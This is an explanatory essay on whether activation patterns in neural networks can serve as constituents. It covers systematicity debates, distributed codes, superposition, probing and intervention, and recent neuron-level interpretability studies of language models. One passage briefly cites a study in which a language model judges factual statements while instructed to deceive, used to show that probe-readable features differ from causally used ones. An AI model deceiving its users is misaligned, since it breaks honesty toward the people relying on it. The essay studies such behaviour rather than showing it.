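# Can Activation Patterns in Neural Networks Act as Constituents?

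## What constituents and activation patterns are, and how one can be tested for being the other

An artificial neural network represents a word, picture or sentence as an activation pattern, a list of numbers with one for each of many simple computing elements. Linguists describe a sentence as a structure made of constituents, parts that contribute both to what the whole means and to how a listener or machine processes it. The constituents of "John loves Mary" include "John", "loves" and "Mary". Since the 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a smaller pattern within a network's activity can play the same role in an encoded sentence that a word plays in a written one. The early arguments concerned small networks that researchers wired by hand or trained on toy problems. Much of the newer evidence comes from large language models, whose internal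 activity researchers can record and alter while the model runs.

### Units, weights and patterns

The computing elements are units, or neurons. Each unit has a value at any given moment, its activation, and sends that value along connections to other units. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever travels along it. A unit that receives activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ through weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ adds up the products,

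w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

and turns this weighted sum into its own activation by means of a fixed function, often a threshold below which the unit stays off. When a network learns, its weights change.

An activation pattern is the list of activations of a group of units at one moment. One can treat it as a vector and add it to other patterns. Because a later unit's input is a weighted sum of activations, a pattern that is the sum of two smaller ones gives that unit the sum of the inputs that the smaller ones would give on their own. Each smaller pattern can thus contribute separately to what happens next, although the fixed function that the unit then applies usually mixes the contributions.

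*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two ways of using units to represent things. A local code gives each thing its own unit. A distributed code represents each thing by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. With a distributed code, what a network learns about one thing also affects how it treats things with overlapping patterns. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights change on the units that are active for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, so the network will tend to treat gorillas as liking onions too.

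Most language models today are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this as an equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. Apart from a rescaling step, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. The rest come from multilayer perceptrons, small networks of the kind described above, which work on one position at a time. Researchers who look for a concept in the stream usually look for a direction, meaning a pattern over many units, because a single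 unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

### The same words in another order

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" consist of the same three words and mean different things. A code for sentences has to keep the words recognisable from one sentence to the other and still keep the sentences apart. The most obvious code, summing the word vectors, fails at this. Take three invented vectors:

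- John = (1, 0, 2)
- loves = (0, 3, 1)
- Mary = (2, 1, 0)

Their sum is (3, 4, 3) for both sentences, because the order of addition makes no difference. Later units therefore receive the same numbers for both sentences and cannot respond differently to them, whatever the units' weights.

This is a case of what Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem, in which the code leaves open "what goes with what". In their example, one group of units encodes the horizontal coordinate of a dot on a plane, and another group encodes its vertical coordinate. This works well for a single dot, but two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Even with one dot at a time, no choice of weights can make a later unit switch on for (x₁, y₁) and for (x₂, y₂) but stay off for (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The weights for each of the first two pairs would have to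 add up to more than the threshold, and the weights for each of the other two would have to fall short of it. But the first two pairs together contain the same four weights as the other two, so their totals are equal.

One remedy is to give every combination its own unit. This makes clear what goes with what, but it takes many units. Locating a point on a plane ten times more accurately, for example, takes a hundred times as many. Hinton and colleagues preferred to combine each part with its role, giving one pattern for John-as-agent and another for Mary-as-patient, and then add these patterns together. In the terms that later became standard, John is the filler and agent is the role. Binding joins the two in one vector, and unbinding uses the role to recover the filler. This method distinguishes the two sentences, but, as Hinton and colleagues state openly, the pattern for John-as-agent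 does not contain the pattern for John. Getting from one to the other requires additional machinery, and one can fairly ask whether John is still a part of the result in any serious sense.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made questions of this kind central to a general case against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks. They compare two imaginary machines that both get from "A and B" to "A". The first has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the longer expression literally contains the shorter one, and the machine can handle any conjunction because it responds to the form. In the network, the labels are there for the human reader, and the node for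 "A and B" has no part that stands for A, only a connection to a node that does.

The argument starts from the systematicity of human thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, just as any native speaker of English who understands one of these sentences understands the other. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book, by contrast, could know one sentence and not the other. Constituent structure would explain why thought is systematic. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part means about the same in both, then anyone who can think one has what they need to think the other. Networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe them, have nodes and causal connections between nodes, but no part-whole relation among the things that carry meaning, so they don't explain systematicity. A network can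 be built to run a symbol system, but then the symbols explain the systematicity and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin 2009) presents this as a dilemma for connectionism. Either it fails to explain systematicity and is inadequate, or it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought and so is not an alternative to one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued against several simple replies. A distributed pattern has parts, but its parts are activations of units, and these need not stand for anything that belongs to the sentence. The units may stand for small features, such as a cup's having a handle, but these are not constituents either. Having a handle is part of the definition of a cup, whereas "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn give more attention to features that include the role, such as John-agent and Mary-patient.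 They point out that the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would then activate exactly the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would separate the two, but their number would approach the number of sentences in the language. And if John-agent and John-patient are unrelated primitives, there is no particular reason for a system that has one to have the other, which is again the systematicity problem.

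Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is a strong criticism of the networks of its day, and its point that "distributed" does not mean "has constituents" still holds. But as a proof that no network could have constituents of its own, it depends on a survey of the available options. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that "nobody has given any indication of how to do it", referring to any better way to get structured symbols into a connectionist architecture. That described the field in 1988 and could go out of date. The premise of systematicity is also disputed. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) argues that natural languages are not systematic, since words of one grammatical kind often cannot replace each other. For example, John can put his gear down, but he cannot stow it down. Such examples count against free substitution across a whole category, but much less against the claim that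 two names can be swapped around a verb.

The argument also yields a strict notion of a constituent. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes two requirements for a complex symbol. It must have other symbols as literal parts, either side by side, as in writing, or one after another, as in speech, and its meaning must depend on the meanings of those parts. The parts of a symbol that meets both requirements are classical constituents, and each is physically present whenever the whole symbol is. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the machine's behaviour must depend on the structure of its symbols. A system with structured expressions would not qualify if its operations ignored that structure.

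Sums of vectors do not easily meet the demand for literal parts. The pattern (3, 4, 3) is the sum of the vectors for John, loves and Mary, but it is also the sum of (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 2), and of infinitely many other sets, and nothing in the numbers marks one division as the real one. Fodor and McLaughlin later raised this kind of objection to a more refined scheme of summed vectors. Hadley of Simon Fraser University reports that, in their view, the scheme could not meet the 1988 challenge. If one division is the real one, the reason must lie in what the rest of the network does with the pattern, which can be tested.

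### Four questions for a candidate part

1. Can one recover the part from the whole? Given only the pattern for "John loves Mary", some procedure should be able to return "Mary".
2. Does later processing use the part? If researchers remove or replace the supposed pattern for Mary while the network is running, the output should change as it would if the sentence had contained a different name.
3. Does the same pattern do the same job in new combinations? Mary's pattern should work with verbs and partners, and preferably in roles, that it did not occur with before.
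4. Is the whole distinct from the same parts rearranged?

A pattern could meet all four criteria without being a classical constituent, because none of them requires the part to be literally present in the whole. The test omits this requirement because literal presence is what the two sides disagree about, and requiring it would settle the dispute by definition.

Researchers usually test for recovery with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off an activation pattern. A probe can work even on the failed code above. A unit with the weights (1/13, −2/13, 6/13) gives 1 for John's vector and 0 for each of the other two, so it gives 1 for (3, 4, 3), correctly indicating that John is in the sentence. It gives the same output for "Mary loves John". Probes can therefore recover every word perfectly from a code that has completely lost the words' arrangement. A probe can also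 detect Mary when the network has no reusable pattern for Mary, if the probe has learned to accept a different pattern in each context.

A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues list several reasons. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may use it. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency. A probe with many adjustable weights may compute the property itself, so careful studies also train it on random labels and compare the scores.

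To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change activations during processing and see what changes downstream. They can subtract a vector's component along the direction the probe found. They can also use activation patching, which means running the model on one input, copying some of its activations into a run on another, and checking whether the second run's output changes to reflect the copied activations.

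The two kinds of evidence can conflict in practice. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a pattern as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Of the 200 features that aligned best with a truth probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. The probe-only features therefore had a small effect, but most of what the probe read had little to do with the model's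 answers.

Intervention results can also be hard to interpret. If the output stays the same after an erasure, the model may still have used the erased information, since a second copy or another pathway can take over. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a further complication in two models that handle images and text. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction at a layer where a probe worked well had a clear selective effect of 33 percentage points. A probe also worked well in BAGEL's understanding component, but changing one direction there had no reliable effect, and removing sixteen at once harmed the control tasks at least as much as the target task. The paper interprets this to mean that the information is present but too entangled with the model's general ability to be removed separately.

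## Coloured shapes and car parts: how wiring decides what a pattern does

An activation pattern's effect depends on the weights through which later units receive it. For example, two later units, P and Q, might receive the pattern (2, 1, 1) from three units, and each switch on when its weighted sum is above zero. P has the weights (1, 1, 1), so its sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and it switches on. Q has the weights (−2, 1, 1), so its sum is −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 and it stays off. If the pattern changes to (1, 2, 1), P's sum is still 4, but Q's rises to 1 and Q switches on. Nobody could work out these effects from the patterns without the weights.

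A pattern can therefore be a part for some later units and not for others. A probe is in effect an extra later unit that a researcher adds and trains, so its success does not show that the network itself has a unit with similar weights.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

The choice of patterns also limits what any later unit can do, whatever its weights. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range from local to distributed codes with four ways of representing coloured shapes using units that are either on or off. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Chris Olah (2023) argues that the four codes differ in two ways, rather than along a single scale: whether objects are made of reusable features (composition) and whether features share units (superposition).

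Suppose there are four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), which makes sixteen objects and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of objects. The last column of the table counts the sets that a later unit can pick out when objects appear one at a time. A unit can pick out a set if some choice of weights and threshold makes it switch on for every object in the set and for no others.

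| Code | Units | Units on for a red circle | Sets a later unit can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the red-circle unit | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | the red unit and the circle unit | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | an arbitrary combination | 1,882 |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | B and C for red, E and F for circle | 6,902 |

The local code has one unit for each object. A later unit can pick out any set of objects with weights of 1 from their units and 0 from the rest, even a set that includes red circles and blue squares but not red squares or blue circles. Two objects can also appear together without confusion, because each activates its own unit.

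A probe with a weight of 1 on each of the four red units detects red perfectly here. Yet Olah does not think this code has a red feature, and the patterns support his view. A red circle and a red square share no active unit, so nothing in the code is common to all red things. The grouping of these four unrelated units comes from the probe. A researcher could show this by leaving red stars out of the probe's training. The red-star unit would then never be on during training, so a weight that started at zero would stay there, and the probe would fail to detect red stars.

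The semi-local code has four colour units and four shape units, and each object switches on one of each. Red is now a part in a fairly full sense. The same unit is on for every red object, and a probe trained to detect red in circles, squares and triangles would also work on stars. Switching the red unit off and the blue unit on turns the representation of a red star into that of a blue star. But this code is less flexible than the local code in some ways. A later unit can pick out red things, red circles, or everything that is red or circular, but it cannot pick out only red circles and blue squares. Representing two objects at once also raises the binding problem. Both limits arise for the same reasons as they do with the coordinates of dots on a plane.

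In the highly distributed code, four units represent all sixteen objects, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers. Each object gets one on-off combination, and the combinations for two red objects need not resemble each other. If the objects get their combinations at random, a later unit has an 88 in 1,820 chance, or about one in twenty, of being able to pick out exactly the four red objects. A probe with an extra layer could still learn to detect red by memorising the four red combinations. That would be the same false positive as in the local code, with even less reason to count red as a part. Olah adds that such a code generally cannot represent in-between cases, such as a purple square with rounded corners, because the patterns between two objects' patterns already stand for something else or for nothing.

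The semi-distributed code uses separate units for colour and shape, but colours share units with each other, and so do shapes. In Olah's example, units A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. One way to complete the code is to let B and C represent red, A and C blue, and all three yellow, with the same scheme for shapes over D, E and F. A later unit with weights (−2, 1, 1) on A, B and C then receives 2 for red, −1 for green or blue, and 0 for yellow, so with a threshold of 1 it detects red in every shape. Red is still a part of the code, as it was in the semi-local code, but it is now a pattern over several units instead of a single unit.

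This code also shows why physical presence is a poor guide to constituency. Both of red's active units are on whenever an object is yellow, so in one sense the pattern for yellow contains the pattern for red. But the red pattern contributes nothing to the meaning of the yellow one, and the red detector, which has a negative weight on A, correctly stays off. If a red object and a green one appear together, A, B and C all come on, which is the same pattern as yellow. The semi-local code avoids this problem for colours because its red and green units can both be on.

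### Why free combination uses up units

The confusion of red and green with yellow is a case of a general trade-off between how many features a group of units can represent and how freely those features can combine. A group of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n can be at most m. If exactly one feature occurs at a time, only n patterns are needed, so n can be as large as 2ᵐ. The two extremes are the local code, which uses sixteen units for sixteen objects that can appear in any combination, and the highly distributed code, which uses four units for sixteen objects that must appear alone.

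The number of features that a group of units can represent depends on how many features occur together. Twenty units can represent at most 20 features that combine freely, or 1,048,576 that occur one at a time. If up to two can occur at once, the limit is 1,447, because a set of n features then has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 combinations. For any fixed number of simultaneous features, the limit still grows exponentially with the number of units. These are only upper limits, since distinct patterns can be hard to tell apart with a weighted sum. Olah points out that retrieving items from the densest codes takes a nonlinear step.

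Trained networks usually have graded activations, so a feature corresponds to a direction and its strength can vary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have numbers to represent them. They trained a network to compress n artificial features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the originals. The compressed pattern was h = Wx, where x lists the feature values and each column of W is one feature's direction. The reconstruction was ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two numbers, a network whose features were usually present stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions no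 longer all at right angles.

The simplest arrangement that appeared was a pair of features in opposite directions, represented by a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, a later unit that receives h recovers x₁ and one that receives −h recovers x₂, as long as each applies a nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the two units correctly give 0.8 and 0. But if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the units give 0.3 and 0, so the second feature is lost and the first is reduced by more than half. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can tolerate it when the features rarely occur together, and the nonlinear step filters out small amounts of it.

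This constrains a code with constituents, because constituents are meant to occur together, in many combinations. The constraint is not prohibitive, though. A sentence contains only a few of the many thousands of words in a language, so most words are absent at any moment, as superposition requires. Problems should arise mainly when words that share directions also tend to appear in the same sentence.

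### Wheels below and windows above

Weights can determine which arrangement of the parts counts, as well as which parts count. A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every place in an image. A wheel detector in such a network has a separate activation for each place, which is high where there is a wheel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in one of InceptionV1's middle-to-late layers. The detector receives features from a small patch of the previous layer's grid and responds to windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom.

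In a simplified version with only two places, the car unit's weights might be as follows.

| | Windows | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the car unit receives 1 + 1 = 2. An overturned car has them the other way round, so the unit receives −1 − 1 = −2. The wheel detector responds the same way in both cases, only in a different place. The requirement that wheels be at the bottom is in the car unit's weights, not in the wheel detector. Another unit could receive the same activations through the opposite weights and respond to overturned cars.

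A convolutional network uses the same weights to detect wheels everywhere in an image, so a network that can detect a wheel at the top can also detect one at the bottom. This makes "wheel at the top" and "wheel at the bottom" unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-agent and John-patient, which are unrelated features, so that a system could have one without the other. The network therefore has a limited systematicity that comes from its wiring. But its designers put the shared weights there, and the sharing covers only places in an image. Agents and patients have no equally obvious grid across which to share weights.

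The same network also has wiring that preserves an arrangement at first and then discards it. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Units in each pathway inhibit units in the other, and some units respond to a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. Both pathways then excite units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. A probe could detect the direction at the earlier stage even though these last units respond the same way to both directions.

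This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the weights are the connections through which one unit affects another. Olah and colleagues' strongest case was a simpler family of units, the curve detectors. They could see from the weights how the network builds these units from simpler line and curve detectors, and how later units for circles and spirals use them. They also set weights by hand, based on their understanding, and got units that behaved much like the originals. Since the circle and spiral units both use curve detectors, the same part enters into several wholes, which the car detector alone does not demonstrate.

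In the layer after the car detector, Olah and colleagues found no new unit for cars. The car detector's output went to several units that mainly responded to dogs. The researchers concluded that the network was saving units by storing cars in superposition with dogs. Later layers could recover each of them as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calling the superposition reading an error because no later unit recovers the car from that combination of dog units. A car pattern that an outsider can describe but that no unit uses has no role in the network as a car pattern. The two authors had, in effect, looked at how the network produced a pattern and assumed that later units would use it.

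The interpretation of another famous unit in the same network has changed in a similar way. The unit responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues explicitly denied that it was detecting anything the cats and cars had in common. Cammarata now holds that it was responding to a V shape in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

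### Can a single neuron be a part?

These corrections matter because language-model researchers had largely given up on single neurons in favour of directions and the features that sparse autoencoders find. Whether it makes sense to ask about single neurons depends on the wiring. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some layers the individual units have no special status. Multiplying all the activations by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that receive them by M⁻¹, changes the units' activations but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. This is broadly true of the residual stream but not of the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, and mixing the sums beforehand would change the result.

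Cammarata's essay concerns these inner neurons. From a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so many neurons could still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata adds that the estimate depends on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation one tries to explain. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks apparent mixtures usually arise this way, as a neuron's central meaning spreads to neighbouring ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

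In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others, although Tigges and colleagues say that some really do have several.

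Critics mostly question how widely such findings apply. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of top models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The claim about single neurons could still be true, since each of the 286,000 could have a clear job, but a description of one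 neuron explains very little of what a large model does with a word.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures how often a neuron's contribution mixes concepts on a particular occasion, unlike Cammarata's 90 per cent, which concerns how many jobs a pole has across all its uses.

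The difference is clearest in a neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", so it makes the same contribution to the units that receive its output. A list of its inputs would show only two unrelated topics, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention the name John. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so later layers at different depths can use the same contribution in much the same way.

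These results do not require a choice between neurons and patterns. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so one unit inside the perceptron becomes a pattern over many units in the stream. The stream also has a greater need for superposition because all layers share it. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that features are compressed in the stream, with little or no superposition among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also provide experimental support for the usefulness of neurons. They found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders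 do.

Larger items can still need many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is roughly what one would expect of a compositional code, which represents a whole through several meaningful parts. But these parts do not by themselves encode how they are arranged. The John neuron can scale or reverse the vector it adds, but the vector itself is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. If the model distinguishes the two, it must use something else, such as the token position where the vector is added or another pattern that marks John's role.

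## A cup of coffee: parts whose pattern changes with context

The John neuron adds the same vector in every sentence, and written words are just as constant. "Coffee" has the same six letters whether it follows "cup of" or "can of". In a distributed code, however, the pattern for a part often varies with the whole it belongs to. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) illustrated this variation with a cup of coffee in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, and considered it a real difference between networks and symbol systems. Critics took it as a reason to doubt that such patterns are constituents at all.

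### Subtracting the cup

Pylyshyn proposed the procedure in a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. One subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee, and the remainder should be the network's representation of coffee. Smolensky worked this through for an imaginary group of units, each representing a small feature of a scene.

| Unit | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Remainder |
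|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup, a liquid that touches porcelain and has the cup's curved sides. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* by Eric Lormand, drawing on a 1989 manuscript by Smolensky, describes the remainders from other starting points. Subtracting the can from a can with coffee leaves burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder. Subtracting the tree from a tree with coffee leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air. Subtracting the man from a man with coffee leaves the cup as well as the coffee.

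Smolensky concluded that a network's patterns have constituents only approximately. The boundary between the parts is vague, since "brown liquid touching porcelain" describes where coffee and cup meet and doesn't clearly belong to either. Coffee also has no single pattern, only a family of patterns that resemble each other. Unlike a written word, whose context is the other words around it, a coffee pattern reflects its context in which of its own units are on. Smolensky thought this variation did little harm, because the patterns' common features lead later units to treat them alike. Approximate sameness would then serve nearly as well as the exact sameness of written symbols.

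Subtracting one pattern from another is weak evidence that the remainder is a part. For any two patterns x and y, x = y + (x − y), so subtraction always leaves a remainder, and adding it back always restores the whole. One can subtract a blue circle from a red circle even in the highly distributed code for coloured shapes, which represents each object by an arbitrary combination of units. A remainder can reasonably be called a part only if something in it recurs in other wholes and later units respond to what recurs.

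The coffee patterns do poorly on this test, at least with the features in the example. The pattern for coffee in a cup shares the burnt-odour unit with the pattern for coffee in a can, but it shares nothing with the pattern for coffee on a tree, because no unit stands for brown on its own. A later unit that relied on burnt odour would detect coffee in cups and cans, but it would miss coffee on trees and also respond to burnt toast. One also can't move the remainder to a new container. Adding the cup's coffee to the pattern for an empty can gives a can of hot liquid touching porcelain, whereas the network's own pattern for a can with coffee has dry granules in it.

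### Does a part have to stay the same?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, press the familiar dilemma about systematicity against Smolensky. Patterns that change with context seem to leave systematicity unexplained. If "coffee" is one pattern in the thought of a cup of black coffee and an unrelated pattern in the thought of a black cup of coffee, the ability to have one thought does not guarantee the ability to have the other. (Their separate complaint that summed parts are not physically present, which Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, discusses at length, has no grip here, because the coffee units are on whenever the whole pattern is.)

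This seems right about unrelated patterns, but it proves less about patterns that differ only in part. Suppose coffee is (2, 1, 0) in a cup and (2, 0, 1) in a can. A later unit with weights (1, 0, 0) receives 2 in both cases, so it responds to coffee in the same way even though the whole pattern has changed. Another with weights (0, 1, −1) receives 1 for the cup and −1 for the can, so it responds only to the container. In general, if each pattern is a shared vector s plus a vector d that depends on the context, a unit with weights w receives w·s + w·d. The context makes no difference to that unit as long as w·d is zero.

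Patterns that change with context could still act as constituents, even with no shared vector, if the changes follow a rule. The English plural ending sounds different in "cats" and "dogs", but the last sound of the noun determines which version a speaker uses, so anyone who learns a new noun can usually form its plural. Speakers have to memorise "oxen", however. A network that had to learn a separate coffee pattern for every container would be like someone learning a language in which every plural had to be memorised.

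Lormand, who defends the language of thought, also does not treat every kind of context dependence as disqualifying. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* separates two cases. If one symbol changes its meaning from phrase to phrase, the meaning of the part depends on the meaning of the whole, whereas a constituent should contribute its meaning to the whole. If several symbols share one meaning and context determines which of them appears, the whole can still get its meaning from its parts. Smolensky's example is at most a case of the second kind, provided that each coffee pattern would mean coffee on its own.

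### Is the remainder really coffee?

Lormand doubts that it would. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odour", the obvious reading of the two together is "hot liquid and burnt odour". The remainder in the cup example then describes a hot brown liquid with a certain smell and shape. That meaning is the same in any context, and the pattern looks context-dependent only because Smolensky labelled it "coffee". One could check the label by seeing what activates the pattern. By Smolensky's own description, a cup of dried coffee or coffee beans would not activate it, but a hot brown liquid that merely resembled coffee might. On this reading, the pattern is a plain conjunction of simpler symbols, which is the kind of structure a language of thought contains.

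Lormand points out that if a looser label were good enough, the English phrases "hot brown liquid" and "hanging brown beans" would also be context-dependent representations of coffee, and Smolensky would lose the contrast between networks and languages.

The other half of the objection is about what makes the coffee patterns a family. To represent something as coffee, a system must treat the liquid in the cup, the granules in the can and the beans on the tree as the same stuff. If their patterns resemble each other no more than random ones do, family resemblance can't group them. Something else has to, and if that is a further symbol, it looks like the context-independent coffee symbol that Smolensky wanted to do without. Lormand considers one way out, in which the liquid's pattern shares some units with the granules' pattern, which shares other units with the beans' pattern, and the system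 links liquid to beans by following the chain. It is unclear what would stop the chain from continuing to tea or cocoa beans.

 

For the six units in the table, Lormand's objection is hard to answer. A later unit could have a connection from each member of the family, but the grouping would then come from that unit, as it did with the four red-object units in the local code. But Smolensky called the example crude and said that real units would stand for finer features. If a trained network's patterns share a component that later units use, Smolensky could call it the family's common element, Lormand could call it the coffee symbol, and they would have little left to disagree about. Finding out whether such a component exists requires measuring trained networks.

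### One noun as subject and as object

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network to predict the next word of sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After each word, the network copied the activations of its 70 hidden units, which lie between input and output, to context units that fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or as plural. Training started with simple sentences and moved in stages to a mixture in which three-quarters of the sentences had relative clauses. On new sentences, the network's predictions came close to the true probabilities of the next word, with an average cosine of 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

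Elman then examined the hidden units with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of patterns varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In "boy chases boy", the patterns after the two occurrences of "boy" differed along components 1 and 3, which separated subject nouns from object nouns. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs regardless of their role. A noun's pattern therefore changed with its grammatical role along some components, while another component still distinguished it from verbs.

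Component 2 tracked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. The paths for the two sentences stayed apart along this component throughout the relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer mattered. Components 1 and 11 showed embedding. A relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause but in a different region, and the shift indicated which noun the clause modified. The scheme degraded after about three levels of embedding.

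Elman took these results to mean that words are cues that move the network from state to state, not building blocks. A combination lock is similar, since its open state depends on every number dialled although none of the numbers is still there. This interpretation fits the hidden patterns, but the input a word sends to the hidden units is the same in every context. Each hidden unit adds a weighted contribution from the current word to one from the previous state, then applies its nonlinear function to the sum. "Boy" therefore becomes context-dependent only when its contribution is combined with that of the previous state.

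Elman did not alter the hidden activations, and the output units may not use a direction even if patterns vary a lot along it. For example, the network in the study gave two successive relative clauses different patterns even though the prediction task did not require it. The evidence that the network uses component 2 is stronger, because it has to carry the subject's number across the relative clause, and the difference in component 2 lasts about as long as the number is needed. Elman could have tested this directly by changing component 2 and checking whether the predicted verb switched from singular to plural.

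### The same country twice

Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, did intervene on language models. They start from the sentence "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France", which sounds redundant by itself but fine if the listener already knows that she may study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. The two mentions of France then correspond to different possibilities.

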